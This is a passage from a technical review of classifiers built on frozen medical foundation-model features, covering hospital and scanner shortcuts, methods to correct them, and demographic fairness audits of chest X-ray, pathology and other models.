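Stain normalisation adjusts a slide's colours to match a reference slide before the encoder processes it. It doesn't correct differences in resolution or compression. The PathoROB researchers combined it with a method that corrects the features, but Ebbert and Della Corte report that performance still dropped between hospitals. BIFOLD says such corrections reduce hospital-driven errors substantially but not completely.

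ComBat, a method first developed for genetic data, estimates how much each hospital shifts and stretches every feature, then reverses the change while trying to preserve biological differences. In experiments by Carretero and colleagues, ComBat lowered the AUCC in 34 of 48 combinations of encoder, head and dataset. The average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 points. ComBat raised the AUCC in nine of 12 combinations on lymph nodes but only one of 12 on breast cancer, where CONCH and KEEP lost 4 to 8.5 points.

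Carretero and colleagues suggest that ComBat may have removed useful information about the disease. A hospital's average features depend on its case mix as well as its stain. This dependence also caused problems when researchers subtracted the batch mean from blood-cell features.

An adversarial adapter learns which features to suppress. Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, added one to each of 11 frozen encoders and trained it with DANN, treating each hospital as a domain and breast cancer type as the class. With UNI2-h, the AUROC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, about chance, while accuracy for cancer type stayed at 92%. With Phikon-v2, the AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.76, and cancer-type accuracy went from 87% to 86%. No encoder lost more than about one percentage point of cancer-type accuracy.

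These results may be too favourable because Zhang kept only patches that CONCH had already classified correctly with more than 80% confidence, which left out the difficult cases. The test patches also came from the same four hospitals as the training patches, so the experiment doesn't show whether the adapter improves diagnosis at a new hospital. DANN lowered diagnostic scores on mammograms from several datasets.

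### Training the head on repeated scans

Henriksen and colleagues left the features alone and trained the head to give consistent answers. Their training slides had been scanned on at least two machines, and they added two penalties to the usual classification loss:

- A contrastive loss makes the head's internal features similar for the same spot of tissue on different scanners, and different for different patients.
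- A squared-error loss penalises differences between the final scores. If a slide scores 0.7 on one scanner and 0.5 on another, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04.

With these penalties, agreement between images of the same patient rose above 95% for six of the eight encoders, and accuracy at predicting the outcome stayed about the same or improved. The benefit was larger for predicting whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, where AUROC rose significantly for all eight encoders. With Virchow2, AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73 and agreement from 83% to 97%. Giving the penalties too much weight reduced accuracy. The best weight varied from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, so developers need a separate set of slides to choose it.

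This is the strongest evidence for a remedy that leaves the encoder frozen, because it covers 27,042 slide images and tests the final predictions on patients from outside the training data. The finished classifier needs only one scan of each slide, but training it requires repeated scans, and obtaining them is the main obstacle. More scanners seem to help. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues had earlier used a contrastive loss to train heads that predict a lung-cancer mutation (*Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, 2025). According to Henriksen and colleagues, that method improved robustness by 21% with two scans of each slide and by 34% with six.

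### Fine-tuning the encoder, then freezing it again

Developers who have the encoder's weights can make the encoder itself less sensitive to scanners and stains, then freeze it and train heads as usual. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) introduces one such method, SPECTRA. It adds LoRA modules to the encoder and trains them on PLISM, a public set of images showing the same tissue under 13 stains and seven scanners.

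During training, the encoder gets a patch from one combination of scanner and stain and has to find the same piece of tissue among 900 patches from another combination. All 900 share a scanner and stain, so only information about the tissue can identify the right one. The published versions needed 100 to 200 training steps.

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten encoders for the same purpose but did not publish their method. The table compares the two studies on the five encoders they share. The last two columns show SPECTRA's effect on the average AUROC for 38 other tasks, such as predicting mutations from slides.

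| Encoder | Index before | Index after, Filiot and colleagues | Index after SPECTRA | AUROC before | AUROC after SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.649 | 0.687 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.675 | 0.698 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.664 | 0.690 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.673 | 0.690 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.679 | 0.688 |

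Filiot and colleagues raised the average PathoROB index across all ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. The average score on 63 slide-level tasks, including tumour grading and survival, rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and every encoder improved. Some encoders got slightly worse on other benchmarks, and Phikon's index on Camelyon remained low, rising only from 0.01 to 0.24.

SPECTRA had clearer drawbacks. Calibration got worse for four of its seven encoders. On one TCGA classification benchmark, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. This could be a good sign, because SPECTRA may have removed information about the site, which a classifier can use to guess the cancer when each site code in TCGA belongs to a single cancer type. But SPECTRA may also have removed useful information about the tissue, and we can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right.

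SPECTRA's gains on PathoROB are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same index to decide when to stop training. Neither study directly tested whether a diagnosis stays the same when the hospital or scanner changes. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a similar adapter on heavily altered images and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information. This is also evidence about the features, not about diagnoses.

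Filiot and colleagues also investigated why correcting the final features may not be enough. In a plot of the embeddings, changing the scanner seemed to move every point by about the same amount, which a simple subtraction could reverse. But when they matched patches across scanners using features from each layer of H-Optimus-0, the fine-tuned version reached a given level of success about eight layers earlier than the original, so fine-tuning had changed how the encoder processed the image well before the final output. The drawback of fine-tuning is that users must recompute any stored embeddings and retrain their heads.

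### Clinical notes from two hospitals

Hospital shortcuts also occur in text. In *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to detect signs of drug abuse in clinical notes. The notes came from chronic pain patients at the University of Washington and intensive-care patients in MIMIC-III, a public database. The classifiers were logistic regression heads on frozen embeddings from either Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder, or Llama 2, a language model.

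Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on notes from two sources, with drug abuse one-third as common in one source as in the other. They then varied this ratio in the test data while keeping the overall rate of drug abuse fixed, and performance fell as the ratio moved away from its training value. They measured the decline by the slope of a line, where zero would mean that the ratio had no effect. With drug abuse in 20% of notes, the slope was 0.012 for Llama 2 and 0.016 for a simple classifier based only on which words appeared. Llama 2's frozen embeddings improved predictions overall but made them only slightly less sensitive to the source.

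A method called backdoor adjustment reduced this sensitivity without changing the encoder. The head receives the source of each note as an extra input during training, so it has less reason to infer the source from the wording. To classify a new note, it makes one prediction for each possible source and averages them according to how common the sources are:

P(drug abuse | note) = Σ P(drug abuse | note, source) × P(source)

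If a note would get a probability of 0.6 from one source and 0.2 from the other, and the sources are equally common, the adjusted probability is 0.4. The adjustment reduced the slope from 0.035 to 0.005 for Sentence-BERT. The improvement was small for Llama 2, which was less sensitive before the adjustment.

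## Do classifiers built on frozen features serve some groups worse?

Classifiers built on frozen features often serve some groups worse. On chest X-rays, they tend to miss disease more often in younger patients and Black patients, while the results for women vary between audits. It is much less clear that freezing causes these gaps, because networks trained without freezing have gaps too, and most audits compare systems that differ in several ways at once.

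### An audit of Google's chest X-ray encoder

Glocker and colleagues compared classifiers built on a frozen encoder, CXR Foundation, with a network fine-tuned on the same images. They used 127,118 X-rays of 42,884 Asian, Black and white patients from CheXpert, with 76,205 of the images for training. They trained three classifiers on CXR Foundation's embeddings, one linear and two nonlinear with three and five hidden layers. The fine-tuned network was DenseNet-121, which is smaller than CXR Foundation and was pretrained on everyday photographs.

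A simple comparison between groups can mislead if one group is older or has more disease. Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test images to balance race, age and disease rates. They gave each classifier a single cut-off, chosen so that it wrongly flagged 20% of all the patients who did not have the finding, and applied this cut-off to every group. They then calculated Youden's J:

J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

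J is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags patients at random. Suppose a classifier detects 72% of cases overall, with false alarms for 20% of the other patients. Its J is 0.72 − 0.20 = 0.52. If it detects 70% of cases among women, with false alarms for 22%, its J for women is 0.48. The difference is 0.04, or 7.7% of the overall J. The audit reports its gaps as relative percentages like this one, not as percentage points of accuracy.

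For "no finding", the label for an X-ray without disease, J was 6.8% to 7.8% below average for women, depending on the head. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), J was 10.7% to 11.6% below average for Black patients. The heads ranged from linear to five hidden layers, but the choice of head had little effect on either gap.

DenseNet-121 had smaller gaps between groups than the frozen encoder. It also performed better overall on the four labels tested, most clearly for an enlarged heart, so this audit showed no trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

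Glocker and colleagues also used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the embeddings varied most, then tested whether groups differed along the first three, which mainly reflected disease. In CXR Foundation, 10 of 12 comparisons by sex or race showed a significant difference, compared with 4 of 12 in DenseNet-121. This is evidence that the features contain demographic information, but not that the heads used it.

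### How much can freezing explain?

Glocker and colleagues argue that freezing is more likely than full fine-tuning to preserve a bias from the pretrained model, because the features don't change. If the features separate patients by sex or race, the classifier head will probably learn a different rule for each group. In the yellow-square experiments, rebalancing the target data fully corrected the planted bias only when all the weights could change, which supports this argument.

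The audit can't show that freezing caused the gaps, because the two systems also had different pretraining. Most of CXR Foundation's pretraining X-rays, over 700,000, came from India, and their labels marked each image as normal or abnormal. DenseNet-121 was pretrained on everyday photographs and then fine-tuned on CheXpert. Glocker and colleagues suggest that the large share of Indian patients may have contributed to the racial gaps, but they had too little information about the training data to check. They conclude only that freezing may partly explain the differences.

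Dividing by the average J also makes a weak classifier look less fair. A gap of 0.05 is 10% of an average J of 0.5, but 8.3% of an average of 0.6. This probably accounts for only part of the difference, because Glocker and colleagues also found larger gaps in AUROC for the frozen encoder.

A better test would compare the subgroup gaps of a head trained on an encoder's frozen features with those of a second copy of the encoder, fully fine-tuned on the same images. Outside researchers could not do this with CXR Foundation in 2023, but they can now that Google has released the weights. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, also describes the evidence on whether partial freezing, through LoRA and similar methods, affects fairness as inconclusive.

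### Counting missed diagnoses

Youden's J combines two kinds of error with different consequences. For the label "no finding", a false positive is a sick patient classified as healthy, and a false negative is a healthy patient classified as sick. The false positive is usually worse in screening because it can delay treatment. Many audits therefore report the underdiagnosis gap, which is the difference between two groups in the false-positive rate for "no finding". For a particular disease, they compare false-negative rates instead.

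A classifier can have the same J for two groups and still have a large underdiagnosis gap, as in this invented example.

| Age group | Sick patients called healthy | Healthy patients called sick | J for "no finding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 30% | 10% | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 |
| Older | 15% | 25% | 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60 |

This could happen if most young people in the training data were healthy and the head learned to give all young people healthier scores. If it still ranked the patients within each age group equally well, AUROC would not reveal the problem either.

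In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) measured underdiagnosis gaps for nonlinear heads on frozen encoders. They sampled 15,000 CheXpert patients, kept 3,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment with three different splits. The table shows the average gaps for RAD-DINO and BiomedCLIP, an encoder trained on biomedical images and text.

| Group | Compared with | BiomedCLIP | RAD-DINO |
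|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 60 to 80 | 16.7 points | 13.6 points |
| 40 to 60 | 60 to 80 | 8.6 points | 6.9 points |
| Black | white | 9.5 points | 10.6 points |

With BiomedCLIP, the classifier labelled sick patients as healthy more often if they were under 40 than if they were 60 to 80, a difference of about 17 percentage points. The gaps between women and men were close to zero. Glocker and colleagues found a lower J for women on "no finding" in the same dataset, but they used a different encoder, a different measure and a balanced test set, so the two results don't contradict each other.

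Askari and Golnari also tested heads trained on NIH X-rays, and describe the gaps there as small and the pattern as different from the one on CheXpert. But the underdiagnosis rate on the NIH data was 5.7 to 9.8 points lower for patients aged 60 to 80 than for those aged 40 to 60, much like the difference on CheXpert. The paper measures each gap against the largest age group, which was 60 to 80 in one dataset and 40 to 60 in the other, so the results look less alike than they are. The Black–white gap could not be checked on the NIH data because they do not record race.

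These figures describe classifiers that a hospital could build from frozen encoders, but they don't show what freezing contributed, because Askari and Golnari did not fine-tune either encoder for comparison.

### A foundation model compared with radiologists

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) audited CheXzero, a version of CLIP further trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. The audit covered about 859,000 X-rays from five datasets in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. CheXzero made zero-shot diagnoses using pairs of sentences such as "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". These diagnoses used no trained head, so the audit measures bias in the pretrained model. A head trained on the same features could have larger or smaller gaps between groups.

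Radiologists' readings were available for only two of the datasets. On 666 CheXpert X-rays, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists, or more so, for three findings (AUROCs of 0.917 to 0.938). But its underdiagnosis gaps by sex, age and race were larger than the radiologists' average gaps. Yang and colleagues report similar results on VinDr, a set of 5,323 X-rays from Vietnam without data on race.

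The comparison by race relies on very few patients. Black patients account for about 5% of the CheXpert images in the study. If the share is the same among the 666 test images, only about 36 come from Black patients, and fewer still show any one disease. The paper gives P values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, but these seem to come from repeatedly resampling the same 666 images, and resampling can't make up for the lack of patients. Radiologists also supplied the reference diagnoses. If radiologists in general tend to miss a disease in one group, the reference diagnoses will contain some of the same errors, and the human readers will look fairer than they are.

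The largest dataset, MIMIC, gives more precise estimates. Among women with disease, CheXzero classified those aged 18 to 40 as healthy about 20 percentage points more often than those over 80. It also underdiagnosed women more often than men and Black patients more often than white patients, and it underdiagnosed Black women at a still higher rate.

In general, the groups with more underdiagnosis had less overdiagnosis, as in the invented example. Part of the gap therefore probably comes from applying one cut-off to groups whose scores differ overall, rather than from an inability to recognise disease in some groups. Missed diagnoses are just as harmful either way, but the cause affects which correction is likely to work.

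Yang and colleagues used PadChest, the Spanish dataset, to test 48 findings that CheXzero recognised reasonably well. The underdiagnosis gap between women and men exceeded 5 points for 31 of them, and the gap between the youngest adults and people over 80 exceeded 20 points for 45. Some of the most extreme values are unreliable. The age gap for tracheostomy tubes was 100 points, but only 163 images across all ages showed one.

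Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with a DenseNet trained on diagnostic labels. The two models had almost the same AUROC for "no finding" on MIMIC, 0.85 and 0.84. CheXzero had smaller gaps between groups on MIMIC, the source of its pretraining images, but generally larger gaps on the other four datasets. A fairness test at the hospital that supplied the training data therefore does not reliably predict the gaps elsewhere.

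### Do better encoders have smaller gaps?

In pathology, better frozen encoders have narrowed the gaps between groups. Mahmood Lab's *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (2024), by Vaidya, Chen and colleagues, tested classifiers that identify subtypes of breast and lung cancer and predict IDH1 mutations in brain tumours. The training slides came from public archives in which most patients are white. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers work, says in its announcement *Researchers Reduce Bias in Pathology AI Algorithms Using Foundation Models* that the test slides came from more than 4,300 patients.

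With common methods, AUROC was higher for white patients than for Black patients in all three tasks, by 3.0% for breast cancer, 10.9% for lung cancer and 16.0% for the mutation. Vaidya and colleagues then compared a ResNet-50 encoder trained on everyday photographs with two encoders trained on tissue slides, CTransPath and UNI. They extracted the features before training heads on them, so all three encoders were frozen.

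The richer features from self-supervised foundation models reduced the gaps. Standard corrections applied to weaker encoders, such as giving extra weight to underrepresented groups during training, helped less, and Mass General Brigham describes their effect as marginal. The better encoders did not eliminate the gaps, and some groups had few patients.

This is good evidence that using a foundation model doesn't necessarily make a classifier less fair. It doesn't show whether freezing the model does, because the study included no fine-tuned versions of the same encoders. A frozen UNI could have smaller gaps than a frozen ResNet-50 and still have larger gaps than a fully fine-tuned UNI.

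In December 2025, Harvard Medical School also reported that several major pathology models diagnosed cancer less well in some groups defined by gender, race and age. According to ReachMD, a medical news and education service, about 29% of the diagnostic comparisons showed a disparity. The affected patients included African American patients and some men in lung-cancer tasks, and younger patients in breast-cancer tasks. The researchers attributed much of the gap to underrepresentation, different rates of disease and subtle molecular differences between groups. A tumour type that differs biologically in one group could be harder to recognise with any encoder.

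For eye images, the choice of encoder made little difference to the accuracy gaps between groups. *Benchmarking Vision Encoders for Image Classification in Ophthalmology* compared accuracy for women and men, and for people under 60 and people aged 60 or over. Across the 34 encoders, higher accuracy for one group mostly went with higher accuracy for the other, and the gap stayed about the same whether the encoder had learned from eye images, tissue slides or everyday photographs.

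The benchmark paper suggests that the gaps may come from the eye datasets. If pretraining were the main cause, the network with no pretraining should have stood out in the comparison, but it didn't. Women were the majority in the datasets that recorded sex, and the classifiers were more accurate for women, which also fits this explanation. However, the paper doesn't specify whether the fairness plots used frozen or fine-tuned encoders, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether the extra errors were missed diseases or false alarms.

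Domain shift may explain the difference between the pathology and eye results. Vaidya and colleagues trained on one collection of slides and tested on others. The eye benchmark divided each dataset into training and test images, so both came from the same source. Weak features may do the most harm when a classifier has to handle both a new hospital and a group that was rare in its training data. The two studies also used different diseases, groups and measures, so this is only a possible explanation.

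### Changing the head or its training data

A more powerful head can make a classifier more accurate without making it fairer. In *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of head on frozen RAD-DINO with 332,249 images from MIMIC-CXR. The simplest was a linear head on the usual embedding. The second was a small nonlinear head with about 600,000 trainable parameters. The third had 38 million and took features from four of the encoder's layers instead of only the last. It used attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each image patch.

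Attention pooling had the highest AUROC for all eight labels. For pneumonia, it scored 0.855, against 0.812 for the small nonlinear head and 0.791 for the linear head. But its effect on subgroup gaps was inconsistent. Compared with the linear head, it reduced the gaps between racial groups for lung lesions but increased those between frontal and side views for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). The linear head had the most extreme gaps by race and view, while attention pooling sometimes had moderate gaps across more groups.

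Gupta and colleagues balanced the test set by group while keeping the disease rates unchanged, which makes the comparison fairer. But they measured only AUROC, so they could have missed differences in underdiagnosis at a particular cut-off. The results suggest that hospitals can't count on a larger head to close a gap between groups. The encoder was frozen in every version, so the study didn't test whether unfreezing it would help.

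The head's training data can matter too. Xu, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating the Efficacy of Foundation Embedding Models in Healthcare*, tested Derm Foundation, Google's encoder for skin images. They trained linear heads to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions using 656 photographs with biopsy results. About a third showed light skin, a third medium and a third dark.

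When the training and test images came from people with similar skin tones, performance was comparable between groups, and slightly better for medium and dark skin than for light skin. This is evidence that the frozen features are of some use for dark skin. But performance changed when the skin tones differed. For lesions on light skin, a head trained on medium skin found more of the malignant ones than a head trained on light skin, but a larger share of its warnings were false alarms (its precision was 0.41, compared with 0.56).

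The study is too small to rule out moderate gaps, because each group had only 48 to 74 malignant images. Its design can still help identify why a group gets poor results. If results are poor even with a head trained only on that group, the features may be at fault, or the group's images may be harder to classify. If results improve a lot with such a head, the data used to train the original head were probably a poor match for the group.

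### Audits of speech and faces

*Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) applies a similar design to speech. It trains linear probes to recognise phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, from frozen speech embeddings. It trains some probes on speakers from a single group, defined by gender, age, dialect or ethnicity, and others on equal numbers of speakers from every group. The researchers chose linear probes because a more complex head could learn its own biases, making the encoder's biases harder to identify. They acknowledge that real speech recognition systems use much deeper heads, so a performance gap between groups in the probes may not match the gap users experience.

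Face classifiers can have large gaps between groups even when all the weights are trainable. *FairSplit* (2026) fully fine-tuned a vision transformer on FairFace, a collection of face photographs, to predict whether a person was at least 30. Before any correction, the shares of men and women labelled as 30 or older differed by 23.0 points, a measure called the demographic-parity gap. Freezing can't have caused this gap, since the encoder wasn't frozen.

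However, a classifier can have a demographic-parity gap without making any errors. If 60% of the men in a dataset and 40% of the women are at least 30, a perfect classifier for that label has a gap of 20 points. *FairSplit* also applied its correction to frozen CLIP and DINOv2 encoders, but those tests used CelebA and different labels, such as high cheekbones, so the difference between the two sets of results can't be attributed to freezing.

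## Does a classifier use the demographic information in its features?

A classifier can use the demographic information in its features, but it doesn't have to. Sex and race are easy to predict from frozen chest X-ray embeddings, yet removing them has little effect on how well a linear head detects disease. Age matters more. These findings cast doubt on a common explanation for the subgroup gaps that audits have found:

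1. The features encode a demographic group.
2. The classifier uses this information to predict disease.
3. Using it makes the classifier worse for some groups.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes this reasoning as an implicit assumption of much fairness research in medical AI. In the CheXzero audit, for instance, Yang and colleagues found that a linear classifier on the model's frozen features predicted demographic attributes better than radiologists did. They suggested this could explain why the model missed disease more often in some groups.

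Some developers act on the same assumption by removing demographic information from the features. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) reports a 59% reduction in a new measure of demographic structure. The measure describes the features, so it can't show by itself that the diagnoses became fairer.

### What the embeddings encode

Embeddings encode demographic information. Across six frozen encoders, Kim and colleagues predicted sex with an average AUROC of 0.942 and distinguished Black from white patients with an AUROC of 0.83. Medical pretraining isn't necessary for this, since Askari and Golnari reached 0.98 for sex and 0.76 for race with DINOv2, a general encoder. *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024) showed that embeddings of CT scans also predict sex and age. They predicted race less well, but 94% of the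 patients were white, so the study provides little evidence about race.

Whether researchers detect a demographic attribute in a model's features can depend on the classifier they use to look for it. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025), a nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race little better than chance for almost all the models, and a linear probe failed for some, but a small neural network could still predict it.

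Features can also encode demographic information as a by-product of accurate diagnosis. If a disease is more common in men, a feature that detects the disease perfectly also gives some information about sex. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) show in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that group membership becomes easier to guess as the number of diseases whose rates differ between groups grows.

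### Removing an attribute and retraining the head

Kim and colleagues tested whether heads depend on what the embeddings encode, using 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR, all taken at one Boston hospital. They studied 24 patient attributes: age, sex, race, body mass index and 20 diagnoses from hospital records, such as diabetes. They tested each attribute with ten findings and six frozen encoders, none pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, for a total of 1,440 combinations.

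Their method, residualisation, has four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts every feature of the embedding from the attribute.
2. Subtract the predicted values from the embedding.
3. Train a new linear head on what remains.
4. Measure how far the AUROC has fallen. This fall is the classifier's dependence on the attribute.

For an attribute with two groups, the regression predicts roughly the average of each group. Suppose a feature averages 0.6 for women and −0.6 for men. Subtracting the prediction changes a woman's value of 0.9 to 0.3 and a man's value of −0.4 to 0.2, and both groups now average zero. If retraining the classifier on the adjusted features lowers its AUROC for pneumonia from 0.800 to 0.785, the dependence is 0.015.

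The table shows average results for some of the attributes. Encoding is an AUROC, except for age, where it is the share of the variation in age that a linear regression on the embedding explained.

| Attribute | Encoding | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Age | 0.555 (share of variation) | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.011 |
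| Race (Black or white) | 0.830 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |

The embeddings encoded sex more strongly than any other attribute, but removing it made almost no difference to the classifier. Race ranked 14th of 24 attributes by how much the classifier depended on them. Removing heart failure had the largest effect, although it was harder to predict from the embeddings than sex or race.

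Dependence followed the attribute's association with the finding much more closely than encoding. Kim and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio. For example, if 40% of patients with heart failure have fluid in the lungs, their odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. If 10% of other patients do, their odds are 0.11, and the odds ratio is 6. The size of the odds ratio (on a logarithmic scale) explained 50.6% of the variation in dependence. Encoding explained only another 0.6% in a comparison limited to attributes with two groups. This makes medical sense, because heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs, two of the findings the heads had to detect.

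An attribute's association with the findings doesn't fully explain how much a classifier depends on it. On average, race was about as strongly associated with the ten findings as age was, but dependence on age was eight times as high as dependence on race. Kim and colleagues suggest that race was associated with only a few of the findings, largely through other illnesses. The six encoders put the attributes in almost the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.969 between any two.

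### What residualisation can miss

A dependence near zero doesn't rule out that the original head used the attribute. The head is retrained after the attribute is removed, so it can compensate with other features that carry the same information about the disease. Residualisation therefore measures whether the head needs the attribute rather than whether it uses it.

Dependence is also an association, not a causal effect. Removing heart failure from the embedding removes part of the signal for an enlarged heart, whatever caused the enlargement. A head can therefore have a high dependence on heart failure without first detecting heart failure and then using it to predict the finding.

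The removal is also linear. After Kim and colleagues residualised the embeddings, a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91, and a nonlinear head might use this remaining information. To check, they tried a nonlinear removal method on five attributes. The order stayed the same, with heart failure and age at the top, but dependence on sex and race was about a fifth of that on heart failure, compared with about a twelfth for race under linear removal.

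All the main results come from one hospital, with many emergency and intensive-care patients. A smaller check on CheXpert Plus, which has X-rays from another hospital, also found almost no dependence on race. This check couldn't test the results for heart failure and other illnesses because CheXpert Plus has no linked diagnosis records.

AUROC can also miss shifts in the scores. In *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) trained linear heads on CXR Foundation's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR, then used a regression to estimate how the scores varied with age, sex and race. For fluid around the lungs, being Black rather than white halved the predicted odds, which would turn a probability of 40% into 25%. Yet removing age, sex and race from the embeddings lowered the average AUROC by only about 1.4%.

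This large difference in scores doesn't prove that the head used race either. The regression didn't account for which patients actually had fluid around the lungs. If a smaller share of the Black patients had it, even a perfect classifier would give them lower scores on average. The differences in scores were exactly zero after the removal, but the method guarantees that mathematically.

### Does using the information cause the gap?

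Kim and colleagues also compared dependence on race with the race gap, the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among white, Black, Asian and other patients. Across nine encoders, the gap averaged 0.069, dozens of times larger than the average dependence of 0.0015. Encoders with greater dependence did not consistently have larger gaps. DINOv2 tied for the highest dependence but had the smallest gap (0.056), while a DenseNet trained on NIH X-rays had the lowest dependence and a gap of 0.083.

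Removing race from the embeddings reduced the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070 in the six encoders tested. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, apparently because the classifier head lost useful information about the heart, which hurt some groups more than others. Removing age along with those two illnesses lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 and left the gaps by sex and age essentially unchanged.

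The gap of 0.069 probably overstates the disadvantage of any one group. A gap between the best and worst of four groups can't be negative, so chance differences in small groups push it up. Averaged over encoders and findings, the AUROCs of the four groups ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to this noise and to real differences between the groups, including differences of up to 20 percentage points in how common a finding was.

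Removing race was also unlikely to change these gaps much, whatever their cause. If the head's weights are fixed, subtracting a group's average embedding shifts every score in that group by the same amount, so the order of the patients within the group and the group's AUROC stay the same. The gap could change only if the head was retrained.

The same change in scores can matter a great deal once a cut-off is applied. Askari and Golnari got a different result when they measured underdiagnosis at a cut-off. They removed most of the linear information about age, sex and race from the embeddings of CheXpert patients, then retrained nonlinear heads. The underdiagnosis gap between patients under 40 and those aged 60 to 80 fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP, and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO.

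Some of the age gap seems to come from demographic information in the features, which fits the fairly high dependence on age in the Boston data. The results for race are less clear. The Black–white gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 points with BiomedCLIP, but the change was within the margin of error, and with RAD-DINO it fell only from 10.6 to 9.6. Askari and Golnari removed all three attributes at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The results also come from only three splits of the data.

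A performance gap between groups can exist even if the classifier makes the best possible use of its features. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that the best achievable performance usually differs between groups when their data differ. For example, if one group tends to have milder cases, disease will be harder to detect in that group.

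### Varying how strongly an attribute is encoded

Another approach is to change how strongly the features encode an attribute and measure whether fairness changes with it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*. They trained networks with two heads on a shared encoder, one for a disease and one for age. During training, they multiplied the age head's effect on the encoder by a chosen number. A positive number made the encoder represent age more strongly, and a negative number made it suppress age, as in DANN.

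Each test used 125 networks, trained with 25 values of a parameter and five random starts for each value. A linear probe was then trained to predict age from each frozen encoder, to measure how strongly the encoder encoded age. Unfairness was the rate at which true positives and false positives changed with patients' age. If the networks that encode age more strongly are also less fair, the classifier is probably using age as a shortcut.

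The table gives the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness. (For age, the paper reports these figures with the opposite sign because it measures the error in predicting age.)

| Finding and attribute | Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, age | original (sick patients 3 years older on average) | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, age | altered (sick patients 11 years older) | 0.67 |
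| Fluid around the lungs, age | balanced by age | −0.12, not significant |
| Enlarged heart, race | original | 0.47 |
| Acne, age | original (patients with acne 19 years younger) | 0.18, not significant |

The test gave the expected results when Brown and colleagues strengthened or removed the link between age and disease. It also showed that whether a network encodes age reveals little about whether it uses age. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age after training on the balanced data and by 47% per decade after training on the altered data.

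The acne classifier encoded age and was much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but the test showed no significant sign of a shortcut. Brown and colleagues conclude that the gap probably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older people. However, the correlation was 0.18, compared with the 0.22 that was treated as evidence of a shortcut for fluid around the lungs, which is too small a difference to justify opposite conclusions.

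*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a more consistent link between encoding demographic information and unfairness. The researchers trained thousands of networks on MIMIC-CXR with different methods and settings. For the label "no finding", the correlation between how strongly a network encoded age and its underdiagnosis gap by age was 0.82. The equivalent correlation for race was 0.71 for the label indicating fluid around the lungs. On data from other hospitals, the networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps than those that had been fairest on MIMIC-CXR.

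These networks were not frozen, which may explain the contrast with the results from Boston. When the whole network is trained to predict a disease, demographic information in the last layer is more likely to be there because it helps with that prediction. A frozen encoder is not adapted to the task, so much of the information in its features may be irrelevant to the head.

Shortcut testing needs an encoder that developers can retrain many times. With a frozen encoder, they could vary how much demographic information an adapter's output encodes, though Brown and colleagues didn't try this. *DDxBasis* (2026) uses a test that requires no retraining. It compares sick patients from the group in which a disease is rare with healthy patients from the group in which it is common. A head that uses the group as a cue will rank the healthy patient higher in many of these pairs. The test then reverses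 the groups, so that the cue helps, and takes the difference between the two AUROCs.

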